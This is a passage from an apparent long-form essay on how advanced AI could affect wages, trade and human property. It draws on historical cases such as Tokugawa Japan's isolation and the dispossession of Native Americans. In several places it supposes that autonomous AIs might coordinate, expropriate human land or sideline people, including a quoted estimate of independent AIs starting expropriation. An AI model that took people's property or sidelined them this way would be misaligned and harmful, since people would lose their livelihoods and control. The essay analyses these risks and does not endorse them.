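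He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which could stay at its present level without limiting growth. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, and AI eventually takes part in all of them. Hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary, and some of this work could remain entirely human. It would not make people rich, though, because if a waiter's wage rose above the cost of an artificial replacement, restaurants would buy the replacement.

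Smith expects the value of compute to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, it levels off, as do wages, while output keeps growing. Better software does not necessarily lower that wage. If every task comes to need half as much compute, a worker's labor replaces half as much compute, but each unit is worth twice as much, so her wage stays the same. Her wage falls if the software for her own job improves faster than the rest.

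Labour's share of income tends to zero in either case. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the upper figure, eight billion brains together perform about 10^28. If the world's computers reached 10^30 operations a second, labour's share would be below 1 per cent. Restrepo cites 10^54 operations a second as a possible long-run figure for the world's computers.

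Wages can grow in his extended model, in which AI also does scientific research. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and new ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate, output can grow by 30 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent, which would double pay about every seven years. But the model leaves out rents for land and energy. If these rose as fast as output, a worker's pay would buy less land and energy each year.

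Workers could face a difficult transition to this point. Wages change smoothly when compute is the limiting factor, which gives people time to switch jobs. But if software is the limiting factor, a new program can suddenly take over the last task in an occupation that still needed people. Workers earn a premium until then because only they can do something the economy badly needs, and they lose it all at once, so rising wages are a poor sign that a job is safe.

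### Losing the tools

Restrepo's workers produce with their own skill and need no equipment. Most real workers depend on tools, and according to one pessimistic argument, they would become unable to afford tools before they became unable to afford food. Suppose a cook uses a $10,000 oven that lasts for many years. If investors can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the owner will rent it out for a little over $500 a year. If agents can use $10,000 of equipment to build another $10,000 of equipment every year, the owner will want more than $10,000 a year. A cook who earns an extra $8,000 a year with the oven can't afford that rent, so her income drops to what she can make without one.

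More ovens won't necessarily help a cook who rents hers. As long as agents can keep doubling their equipment each year, the return on investment stays at 100 per cent, and a year's rent on an oven stays about equal to its price. A fall in that price could save her, since a $500 oven would rent for only a little over $500 a year even at that rate of return. Trammell thinks such a fall is possible, because machines that build machines could very quickly make equipment cheap compared with what people consume. The argument is most worrying for workers who need something that agents can't multiply, such as a field or a workshop in a city centre. A cook who already owns her kitchen can keep using it, as Restrepo's "no-AGI zone" requires.

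Agents might also decline human help that costs almost nothing. Patel expects future production to be organised around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agrees, and adds that one weak step can spoil a whole product. If agents carry out all ten steps of a process, each with a 99.9 per cent success rate, about 1 product in 100 fails. If a person with a 95 per cent success rate takes over one step, about 6 in 100 fail. For an expensive product, the extra failures could easily cost the firm more than it saves on that step, even if the person works for free.

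### How much the no-trade result proves

Cai and colleagues reach a pessimistic conclusion by another route. In their model, as described earlier, no trade is always an equilibrium, and trade requires each side at least to double the benefit it gets per dollar. The reason lies in how they calculate what party A gains in the long run:

A's benefit = q / (p + q) × [p b + (1 − p) a]

A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A's. A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends at home and b from each dollar it spends on B's products. The first part of the formula is the share of all money that A ends up holding, and the second is the benefit A gets per dollar.

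Suppose B spends all its money on A, so q is 1, and B's products are 80 per cent better value for A than A's own, so a is 1 and b is 1.8. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If it buys everything from B, it ends up with half the money and a benefit of 0.9. A therefore buys nothing from B, even though B's products are much better value. The less B spends on A, the better value B's products must be before A will buy any. If B spends only a quarter of its money on A, they must offer five times the value of A's own.

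The result depends on fixed prices. By refusing to trade, A doubles its money, and in the model it then gets twice as much benefit from its own products, although it has no more workers, machines or hours than before. In reality, spending twice as much money on the same goods would roughly double their prices. If prices adjusted this way, the doubling rule would disappear, and B's products would only have to be better value than A's own for A to buy them, as in ordinary trade theory.

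The fixed money supply matters less. Suppose it grew by 5 per cent in each round of spending, with the new money divided equally between the two sides, A and B. A could then buy from B without running out of money, even if B never bought anything back. But B's products would have to be more than 21 times better value to make this worthwhile for A. A gap that large is plausible when people buy from AIs but very unlikely when AIs buy from people.

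Cai and colleagues also consider two powerful AIs and two people, and find that in every equilibrium the AIs trade only with AIs and the people only with people. But they assume that any AI gives any buyer more for a dollar than any human does, which rules out comparative advantage because a human seller can't attract customers by cutting her price. In the reports-and-meals example, the agent gives up 10 reports to make a meal itself, so it does better buying one from the cook for 4. The model therefore gives little reason to expect trade to stop where real gains exist. Its point that people who keep buying from AIs must have something to sell them holds up better.

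### Work that people want a person to do

Some work may stay with humans because customers want a human to do it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls such work the relational sector. It includes singers and baristas, but also jobs in which a machine does nearly everything. A doctor might leave the diagnosis and the insurance forms to AI and still deliver the news in person, if patients will pay for that.

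Imas described to Patel an experiment in which participants bid real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When there was only one copy, they valued the human-made print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, its price fell sharply, which Imas explains by the loss of a personal connection with the artist. He said the number of copies made no difference for the AI-made print, although a summary of his essay *What Will Be Scarce?* reports that exclusivity added 21 per cent to the value of AI-made art and 44 per cent to that of human-made art. Imas also cites Starbucks in the essay, which MIT FutureTech (2026) published in part. The company automated much of its work, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

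A modest preference of this kind could in principle keep labour's share of income high. Trammell shows how in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people whose wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human-made goods only 1. But extra machine-made goods quickly lose their value once people have plenty. If each person has one unit of human-made goods, market prices divide spending as follows.

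| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell thinks demand for human-made goods will probably slow the decline in labour's share without reversing it. People may never tire of some machine-made goods, such as extra years of life, and governments may want ever more weapons as long as their rivals do. Human services also take up the customer's time, so people may skip even a free concert if far better entertainment is available. Above all, new products keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, later generations bought cars and smartphones. Similarly, only Coca-Cola can sell its original drink, but that drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over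 half in 1940 to under a fifth because rivals kept inventing other drinks.

For two separate economies, it also matters who has this preference. Imas sees no reason to think that an autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans. The relational sector would then consist of people serving people, with some of their money going to machines. Suppose people spend 40 per cent of their income on machine-made goods in each round and sell the machines nothing. After ten rounds, only 0.6 per cent of the original money would still circulate among them. They would have to stop buying from machines well before that. Nurses and baristas would still have customers, but they would have only the income that people could produce without trading with machines, unless someone in the human economy owned something that machines wanted to buy or rent.

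### What happened to the horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived. Smith notes that calories became cheaper over the period, so scarce feed was not the cause of the decline, while city land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses became more valuable in other uses. A horse could not own its stable or pasture, so it lived only as long as its work covered the cost of keeping it or its owner was fond enough of it to pay.

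Imas thinks people may differ from horses because customers sometimes want the person as well as the result. Nobody receiving a delivery cared whether a horse had pulled the cart. The other important difference is that people can own property and influence governments. Someone without property or political influence is in much the same economic position as the horse. Smith's example of people in that position is from India in the late 1800s, where farming for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions. The land could have fed them, but distant buyers could pay more for its crops.

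Smith expects most governments to prevent anything similar by taxing AI owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. He also assumes that humans own the AIs and collect the profits, though he worries that AIs might come to own their means of production. A government funded by taxes from such AIs would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. During the famines, the government of India answered to London, and the people starving could not vote it out.

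## Japan's closed economy, 1630s to 1859

Japan under the Tokugawa clan, whose heads ruled as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 to 1868, is the clearest historical case of a market economy isolated from the outside world. Between 1633 and 1639 the shoguns forbade Japanese people to go abroad, on pain of death, tightened a ban on Christianity and expelled the Portuguese. A rebellion of mostly Christian peasants in 1637 hastened the expulsion. The shoguns also wanted to control the ports so that regional lords could not use foreign trade to pay for armies, as they had during earlier civil wars.

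The Dutch were the only Europeans who could still trade with Japan. They lived on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, with guards on the bridge to the mainland. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) describes how the system worked. A treaty limited the Dutch to one ship a year. The shogun's treasury bought the cargo through its agents and sold it to Japanese wholesalers for a little over twice what it had paid the Dutch. Chinese merchants in Nagasaki faced similar limits, and by the 1820s only three or four of their ships came each year. In the mid-1840s, Japan exported about 1.2 cents' worth of goods per person a year and imported about 0.4 cents' worth.

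Those figures draw on the Dutch and Chinese trade, but regional lords also traded with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. For this reason, many historians now avoid the phrase "closed country" and use "maritime prohibitions", a term found in documents of the time. Permeability was low, but the government let in some things it wanted, including Dutch scientific books and a few weapons.

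The economy grew behind these barriers. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011), in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, report that the population roughly doubled, from 15 million to 30 million. Edo, now Tokyo, grew from a group of fishing villages into a city of over a million, and Japanese merchants ran the world's first futures market for rice. Kyoto's weavers imported nearly all their raw silk until 1683, but by 1747 Japanese farmers supplied 98 per cent of it.

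### Why nobody ended it sooner

To force Japan open, a European power would have had to fight a large, well-organised state from the other side of the world. In 1640 Portuguese envoys came from Macau to ask for trade to resume, and the Japanese government executed 61 members of the mission. When Portuguese warships arrived in 1647, nearly 900 Japanese vessels blockaded them at Nagasaki.

It would also have gained little. Japan's main export under the closure was copper, and the Dutch, the only Europeans trading there, had reason to keep the others out. In the late 1820s, they sold woollen cloth in Japan for between two and a half and almost five times its price in Canton, in southern China, a premium that open trade would have ended.

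The shogunate turned away English traders in 1671 and Russian envoys in 1804. After the second refusal, Russians attacked Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands, and Japan strengthened its northern defences. In 1808 a British frigate entered Nagasaki harbour, demanded supplies and left. None of these incidents changed the policy, so for two centuries the closure met one condition for a stable equilibrium, which is recovering from small breaches.

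### How it ended

By the 1850s, steamships had made distance less of a protection, and Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War had shown what a modern navy could do. Outsiders also had new reasons to come. More American ships were crossing the Pacific to China, and Atsumi and Bernhofen list coal for steamers and safe harbours for whalers among the motives for opening Japan, neither of which depended much on selling to the Japanese.

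Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo in July 1853 with four warships and returned the next year with eight. The treaty he obtained in 1854 opened two ports, secured supplies of coal and promised help for shipwrecked crews. It also promised the United States any privilege that Japan later granted another country, but made no matching promise to Japan. The Japanese negotiators did not object to this, since their own people were still forbidden to travel abroad.

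The American envoy Townsend Harris then spent nearly two years pressing for a commercial treaty. He warned officials that Britain was about to send warships, and that Japan would get better terms from one unarmed man than from a fleet. Japan signed in July 1858. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* ("The World and Japan" Database) was to open Kanagawa and Nagasaki on 4 July 1859 and two more ports later. Americans could live in these ports, lease land and trade with anyone without a Japanese official taking part, which ended the Dejima system. The treaty also capped Japan's import duties. American consuls, applying American law, would try Americans accused of crimes against Japanese people.

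The terms were milder than those imposed on China. They banned opium imports and bulk exports of rice and wheat, and allowed weapons sales only to the government and to foreigners. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands obtained similar treaties within months. Western ships shelled Shimonoseki in 1864, and by 1866 Japan had given up its remaining attempts to restrict the silk trade and accepted a maximum import duty of 5 per cent. Within 12 years of agreeing to supply coal, Japan had nearly free trade, having made one concession at a time, much as in Fearon's model of bargaining over territory.

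### A test of comparative advantage

Economists can rarely observe a market economy before and after it starts trading with other countries. Most closed economies of the twentieth century were at war or under central planning, so their prices were a poor guide to costs. Japan had competitive markets during its isolation, and then foreigners forced it to open quickly to trade. In *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage* (2004), Bernhofen and Brown used this opening as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that isolates the cause they want to study.

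The theory predicts that a country will, on average, export goods that were relatively cheap at home before trade and import goods that were relatively expensive. Suppose a closed country produces 50 bales of silk and 50 bales of cotton, and a bale of either costs 1 ryo, a Japanese gold coin. Abroad, silk costs twice as much as cotton. When trade opens, the country sells 10 bales of silk for 20 bales of cotton. At the old domestic prices, its exports are worth 10 ryo and its imports 20 ryo, so exports minus imports equal −10 ryo. If it had sold 20 bales of cotton for 10 bales of silk, the result would have been +10 ryo, contradicting the theory.

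The same calculation works for any number of goods. According to the theory, the result is negative because people who are better off with trade must be consuming goods they could not have afforded at the old prices. Producers were already earning as much as they could at those prices, so the extra value has to come from trade.

Bernhofen and Brown combined domestic prices from 1851–53, the last years of isolation, with detailed trade records from 1868–75. The gap matters because new technology could also have changed what Japan exported. They argue that technology had little effect before the mid-1870s because Japan imported almost no modern machinery. They also argue that most traded goods, such as silk, tea and cotton cloth, were simple enough to compare across the two periods.

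The result was negative in all eight years, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would give, because the years share the same old prices and have similar patterns of trade. In *Testing the General Validity of the Heckscher-Ohlin Theorem*, Bernhofen and Brown later ran a related test on the land, labour and capital needed to make the traded goods, and the data fit the prediction in every year from 1865 to 1876. Japan had plenty of labour and little land, and in effect it exported labour and imported land.

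### How much the closure cost

The 2005 study turns the same calculation into a limit on what Japan gained from trade. It asks how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford, at the prices of the time, what it could have consumed with open trade. With everything valued at the old prices:

Gain = (imports − exports) − (old output − new output)

In the same example, suppose the country shifts to making 60 bales of silk and 36 of cotton. The value of its output at the old prices falls from 100 ryo to 96, because the workers and land moved into silk are less productive there. The gain is (20 − 10) − (100 − 96), or 6 per cent of its original income. A researcher who doesn't know how much output fell can still say that the gain was at most 10 per cent, because the second bracket can't be negative.

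For Japan, Bernhofen and Brown put the first bracket at about 0.22 ryo per person. No national accounts exist for the early 1850s, so they estimated income by working forward from one region's records for 1840 and backward from national figures for 1878–82. Their estimates range from 2.4 to 4.1 ryo per person, which puts the upper limit between 5.4 and 9.1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). They conclude that Japan gained at most 8 or 9 per cent, and in a later summary they put the figure at about 7 per cent.

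Almost two-thirds of the first bracket comes from woollens and muskets. Japan had no sheep and its gunmaking had stagnated, so Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate what these goods would have cost using the prices of the few that the Dutch and Chinese brought in. The total is therefore sensitive to a few old import prices, but it is still far below the 65 per cent that the economist J. Richard Huber suggested in 1971. Huber's comparison included years when Western machinery was arriving, and relied on urban wages instead of national income.

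The gain was small even though some prices changed greatly. By 1869 the real price of Japan's silk products had doubled, while many imported goods had become 30 to 75 per cent cheaper. But imports were still only about 4 per cent of GDP in the mid-1870s, because Japan already made most of what its people wanted.

### Would separation from AIs cost as little?

Japan's experience supports the idea that a large group with its own land, skills and markets can live apart without becoming destitute. But the 8 or 9 per cent includes only the gain from trading goods that both sides already knew how to make. Bernhofen and Brown think that trade's effects on growth are probably much larger. Between the 1780s and 1840, British inventions cut the real price of cotton cloth by three-quarters, while Japanese spinners still worked by hand. If isolation slows growth by just half a percentage point a year,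 income after 200 years is little more than a third of what it would otherwise have been.

The most valuable imports for people living beside an AI economy might be things they could not make at all, such as cures for diseases. Woollens and muskets mattered most in the Japanese calculation for the same reason, although they were a small part of what people consumed. If AIs mainly offered such goods, separation could cost people far more than a tenth of their income, even if everyone still had enough to eat.

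A national average also doesn't show who was harmed. The closure severely restricted anyone who wanted to travel, trade or practise Christianity, but ending it hurt people too. Cheap foreign cotton forced as much as a fifth of the workforce out of cotton textiles, and one historian estimates that the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

### What protected Japan, and for how long

Japan's separation lasted until outsiders had both a reason to force entry and the ability to do so easily. In 1808 a British frigate entered Nagasaki and met little effective resistance, but no invasion followed. Outsiders acquired both the reason and the ability in the middle of the nineteenth century, partly because of trade between America and China in which Japan had no role. An AI economy might likewise leave people alone for decades because they make nothing it needs, then need a site or an energy source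 that belongs to them.

No higher authority enforced Japan's right to stay closed, and its people had no influence over American or British policy. They relied for protection on their own state, which was losing power relative to the outsiders. Isolation contributed to this relative decline by slowing technical progress, so the closure was partly a transition. The last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, made a similar argument in the 1860s, saying that other countries were making steady progress and that "distance is no obstacle to them".

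### Catching up

Japan then learned the outsiders' technology and became one of the strong powers, which people might not be able to do alongside AIs. The 1858 treaty allowed the government to buy warships and weapons in the United States and to hire American engineers and military experts. Between 1871 and 1873, more than 100 officials toured America and Europe to study their institutions. Japan introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, building on a network of small private schools that had taught commoners during the closure.

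Japan used gunboats to impose a treaty on Korea in 1876. It went to war with China in 1894 and with Russia in 1904, and won both wars. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its special courts in Japan, and in 1911 Japan regained full control over its tariffs. Rivalry among the stronger powers had helped Japan, since it and Britain both feared Russian expansion. If a group of AIs coordinated well, people would have fewer rivalries of this kind to benefit from.

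The Japanese could catch up because they could learn the technology. A student from Nagasaki could become as good an engineer as anyone in Glasgow, and steam engines worked equally well for both. People could copy some AI inventions, but studying how an AI works would not give them its speed or its ability to duplicate itself. They might keep pace by using AI systems of their own, if those systems remained under their control. The human economy would then also depend on AI, and its safety would depend more on that control than on separation from the AI economy.

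People might also have less time to catch up than Japan had. Japan took 53 years after the treaty of 1858 to regain full control of its tariffs, but its rivals' economies grew by a few per cent a year at most. In the earlier growth example, the AI economy would dwarf the human one within that time. Whether people could catch up depends on how long the gap stays small enough to close, and nobody knows how fast AI economies would grow.

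## Native American land: trade, treaties and dispossession

Native American history is a better test than Japan's of whether a stronger society keeps honouring a weaker neighbour's property after recognising it in law. Unlike Japan, which kept foreigners out for two centuries, Native American nations traded with settlers from the beginning, sold them land under written treaties and sometimes sued them in the settlers' courts.

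### Furs, debts and treaties

Early trade gave both sides a reason to keep the peace. European hatmakers wanted beaver fur, and Native hunters knew where the animals lived and how to trap them and prepare the skins. In exchange the hunters got guns, woollen cloth and metal tools that their own craftsmen did not make. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes the economist Jennifer Roback, who notes that this trade was profitable for the English and that war was costly.

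Fur traders wanted Native people to stay on their land and keep hunting, while farmers wanted the land without them. As colonists moved inland and game grew scarce, farming became more important than the fur trade, and Native labour lost most of its value for the colonists.

By then many nations depended on imported goods. The historian Richard White, whose work American Heritage describes, traced how the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos each lost their economic independence. Choctaw hunters bought on credit against future deerskins. In 1805 the Choctaws ceded about four million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went to their creditors. President Thomas Jefferson had recommended this method in a private letter two years earlier. He wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay it off.

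Governments bought most of the land by treaty. In 1763 the British Crown declared that only its representatives could buy Native land, and only at a public meeting, and the United States adopted a similar rule in 1790. The rule prevented disputes over whose law applied when a settler bought a field inside a Native nation. It also kept prices low, because sellers could not invite rival bids. This effect is central to the law professor Eric Kades's *The dark side of efficiency* (2000), which argues that colonists and later American courts and legislatures designed their rules to acquire the continent at the lowest possible cost to themselves.

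At first, buying Native land was the cheapest way for the United States to get it. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, by Carlos, Feir and Redish, explains that the new republic had little revenue and almost no standing army, and feared that Native nations would side with a European power. Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few settlements intruding on Native land would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it cheaper and fairer to send soldiers against the intruders.

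### When taking costs less than buying

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) turned this reasoning into a model in which each side compares what it could get by bargaining with what it expects from a fight. Suppose a valley is worth $100,000 to settlers and to a Native nation alike, and a war would cost each side $20,000. The settlers think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, while the nation puts its own chance at 50 per cent.

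A war is then worth $60,000 to the settlers, so they will pay up to $40,000 for the valley. It is worth $30,000 to the nation, which will accept any price above that. The two sides can agree on, say, $35,000, even though they disagree about who would win.

Now suppose a federal army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere bear the cost. War is then worth $80,000 to the settlers, so they will pay no more than $20,000 for the land. The Native nation still wants at least $30,000, so the two sides fight, even though the war is as wasteful as before.

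A standing army also creates a group with its own interest in fighting. Militiamen had farms to go back to, but professional officers could win promotion, and military officials could win larger budgets. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, calls Anderson's chapter making this argument the best in the book. Bargaining costs also matter, and The American Conservative's summary of the model explains that the two sides were more likely to negotiate when a nation had clear land rights that its neighbours recognised.

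The historical pattern broadly fits. According to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. Anderson and McChesney estimate that the army created during the Mexican War of 1846–48 added almost 12 battles a year, and that its growth before and during the Civil War added about 25. Both estimates account for changes in population and newly settled land.

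Cause and effect are harder to separate than the estimates suggest. Windisch (2018) finds that Native victories in the 1790s, especially the destruction of an American army in 1791, persuaded politicians that the country needed a standing army. The end of treaties is also a poor measure of hostility. Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871 partly because the House of Representatives resented funding agreements that only the Senate could approve, and the government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order.

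A more basic objection is that many of the treaties were not free trades. In the example, suppose the nation comes to agree that the settlers have an 80 per cent chance of winning with the army's help. A war is now worth nothing to the nation, so it might sell the valley for $5,000 without fighting, and the records would include a treaty but no battle. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price of land. Banner (2005), in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, likewise treats voluntary and forced sales as differing only in degree.

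*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds a stage before the bargaining, when settlers choose how much violence to use, for example by burning crops or driving away game. If this raised a nation's cost of going to war from $20,000 to $40,000, a nation that still thought the odds were even would accept $10,000 instead of holding out for $30,000. In the model, outside activists who lower the cost of resistance reduce the violence and raise the price that settlers pay.

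Even a fair price could be worth little if the buyer paid in instalments. In 1851 the Dakota of Minnesota sold about 24 million acres, largely in return for yearly payments. In 1862, after a crop failure, the payments came late and hungry Dakota went to war. Congress then cancelled their treaties and expelled them from the state. Landowners who sell to AIs for a lifelong income, as in Tegmark's mixed zones, would also risk the buyer paying late or not at all.

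### The Cherokee

The Cherokee did most of what American officials asked of them. Cherokee women had long grown corn, and in the early nineteenth century men took up ploughs and livestock. A wealthy minority ran plantations with enslaved Black workers. In 1821 a silversmith named Sequoyah completed a writing system for the Cherokee language. By 1828 the nation had a written constitution, an elected legislature, a supreme court and a newspaper. According to an 1835 census, its farms produced more than its people needed to live.

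None of this made the nation's land safe, and productive farms made it more attractive. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 to buy out Native land within the state's borders, and Georgians grew impatient. Prospectors rushed in after gold was discovered. Georgia declared Cherokee laws void and gave away Cherokee farms and gold lots in a lottery. It also barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people, including those who moved into their homes.

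The Cherokee Nation took Georgia to the Supreme Court. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation", neither an American state nor a foreign country, so they had no right to bring the case there. The court did hear the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that his conviction was invalid.

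Georgia kept him in prison until the next year anyway. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee to move west, did nothing to help them. He probably never made the famous remark daring Marshall to enforce the decision, but he wrote to a friend that the ruling was stillborn because the court could not make Georgia obey.

In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, acting without authority from their government, signed the Treaty of New Echota with federal negotiators. It exchanged all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, brought Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 people from their homes. By a common estimate, 4,000 of them died in camps or on the journey.

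Other nations did better where fewer people wanted their land. Native communities in Michigan had a weaker legal case than the Cherokee, but when federal officials pressed them to go west, most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 people left. Carlos and colleagues suggest that they could resist because Michigan's soil and climate made its land less sought after than Georgia's.

### Bad enforcement and bad law

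The ruling in *Worcester* favored the Cherokees, but nobody enforced it. Laws protecting Native land went unenforced all along the frontier. A federal act of 1807 allowed soldiers to evict squatters, but they rarely did. Native people had few ways to press for more enforcement, since many did not become American citizens until 1924. The Treaty of New Echota promised the Cherokee a delegate in the House of Representatives, and Congress had still not seated one when the nation named a candidate in 2019.

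Squatters used their votes to change the law. Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they had occupied, temporarily in 1830 and permanently in 1841. Carlos and colleagues find that a Native nation became more likely to cede an area once even a few settlers lived in the next county. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. A California senator argued against reserving the land on the grounds that miners would invade it as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army could not expel them.

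Better enforcement might have slowed the Cherokee's loss of land, but legislators who answered to settlers could still pass new laws. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 had already authorised and funded the exchange of eastern land for land west of the Mississippi.

The General Allotment Act of 1887 took more land than removal did, using ordinary legal procedures. Congress allowed the president to divide reservations, which most nations held in common, into private plots. Each head of family received 160 acres, and other people received less. The government opened much of the remaining "surplus" to settlers. It held each private plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they considered competent. Many of those owners soon sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

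John Collier, the commissioner of Indian affairs, told Congress in 1934 that Native landholdings had fallen by 65 per cent, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. Roughly two-thirds of the lost land was "surplus", and most of the rest came from individual owners. Congress ended allotment in 1934.

Like Korinek's human reservation, the trust relied on a ban on sales. The ban gave some protection while it lasted, but the people who wanted the land elected the legislature that could shorten the trust. Removal had not given the Cherokee lasting control of their new land either. The Treaty of New Echota promised that no state would ever include that land without their consent, but Congress imposed allotment on them in 1898, and the land became part of Oklahoma in 1907.

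### Was removal a mistake for the United States?

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs that owned property would have good reason to respect human property. The dispossession of Native Americans is an obvious objection. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi replies that removal was against the United States' own interests. Jefferson had planned for Native people to farm more intensively, sell most of their land and keep secure borders around the rest. Jackson abandoned the plan out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other Native nations then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were longer and more expensive.

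Removal was expensive. When the Seminoles refused to leave Florida, the army fought them for seven years. Access Genealogy puts the force at 41,122 soldiers, compared with 5,031 in the Black Hawk War of 1832. There is less evidence that lost trust prevented later deals. Of the counties where Native nations first ceded land between 1790 and 1871, about a third changed hands after the 1830s. Nations kept signing treaties because their alternatives were getting worse, whether or not they believed American promises.

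Assadi also overstates the difference between Jefferson's policy and Jackson's. The 1802 promise to Georgia dates from Jefferson's presidency, and in the letter about debts Jefferson discusses moving Native people across the Mississippi. The plan's premise, that Native people used land inefficiently, was often wrong. A French traveller in 1669 reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village. Assadi accepts that Jefferson's sales would have been partly coerced, and calls the policy economically rational but not necessarily just. On this account, a stronger party acting rationally might still take most of a weaker party's land.

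Kades offers a less reassuring explanation, in which colonists were brutal to the extent that brutality saved them money and effort. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we look at how removal affected different Americans. It may have been a bad bargain for the United States as a whole, but it was an excellent one for a Georgian who won a Cherokee farm in the lottery, because federal taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden. Similarly, even if expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment, would harm AIs as a group, some of them could profit from it while others bore the losses.

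In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan raised a different problem, that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to expropriate people, and that the others have less reason to hold back once one has begun. If 200 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one starts is 63 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replied that the United States would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson.

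The United States government repeatedly breached its treaties. After prospectors found minerals in the Dakotas, it reduced the Great Sioux Reservation, and in some places it took or renegotiated land five times. Each breach may have led to the next, but the growing power of the United States could also explain them all.

The dispossession of Native Americans shows that violations of property rights can stay confined to one group. Carlos and colleagues find that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Native rights weakened. Fear of losing their own land should have made settlers invest less, but white farmers in Ohio had little reason to think they would be next, because race, citizenship and the vote drew a visible line between them and Native Americans. AIs could draw a similar line between themselves and people.

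### Tasmania and the rarity of total expropriation

Assadi says that conquerors rarely take everything. After Spain conquered Mexico, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. His clearest example of a place where taking everything was rational is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. He says its people had lost much of their technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire, and had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. Colonists killed most of them and sent the survivors to another island, where they gradually died out.

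The outline of the war is right, but the claim about negotiation is doubtful. In the 1820s, colonists' sheep spread across the Tasmanians' hunting grounds, and each side killed hundreds of the other. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled through the bush and persuaded most of the remaining people to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that Robinson had made an agreement with them on the governor's behalf and that they had kept their part. The historian Henry Reynolds takes this seriously as evidence of a negotiated peace that the British failed to honour. Disease was the main reason that only 47 people were left on Flinders Island when the settlement closed in 1847. Thousands of people today trace their descent from the Tasmanians, many through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

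Britain claimed all of Australia, not just Tasmania, without treaties or payment, and Australia's highest court did not recognise native title until 1992. The California nations also lost their land without compensation.

In Assadi's milder cases, the conquerors also wanted labour or taxes from the people they ruled. Spain and Britain ruled large populations, and local nobles helped to collect both. By Assadi's account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser pointed out that living farmers could pay taxes. Settlers in Georgia and Tasmania, however, wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants. AIs that could do all human work better and more cheaply would be in much the same position as those settlers, unless they valued people for other reasons.

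### What carries over to AIs

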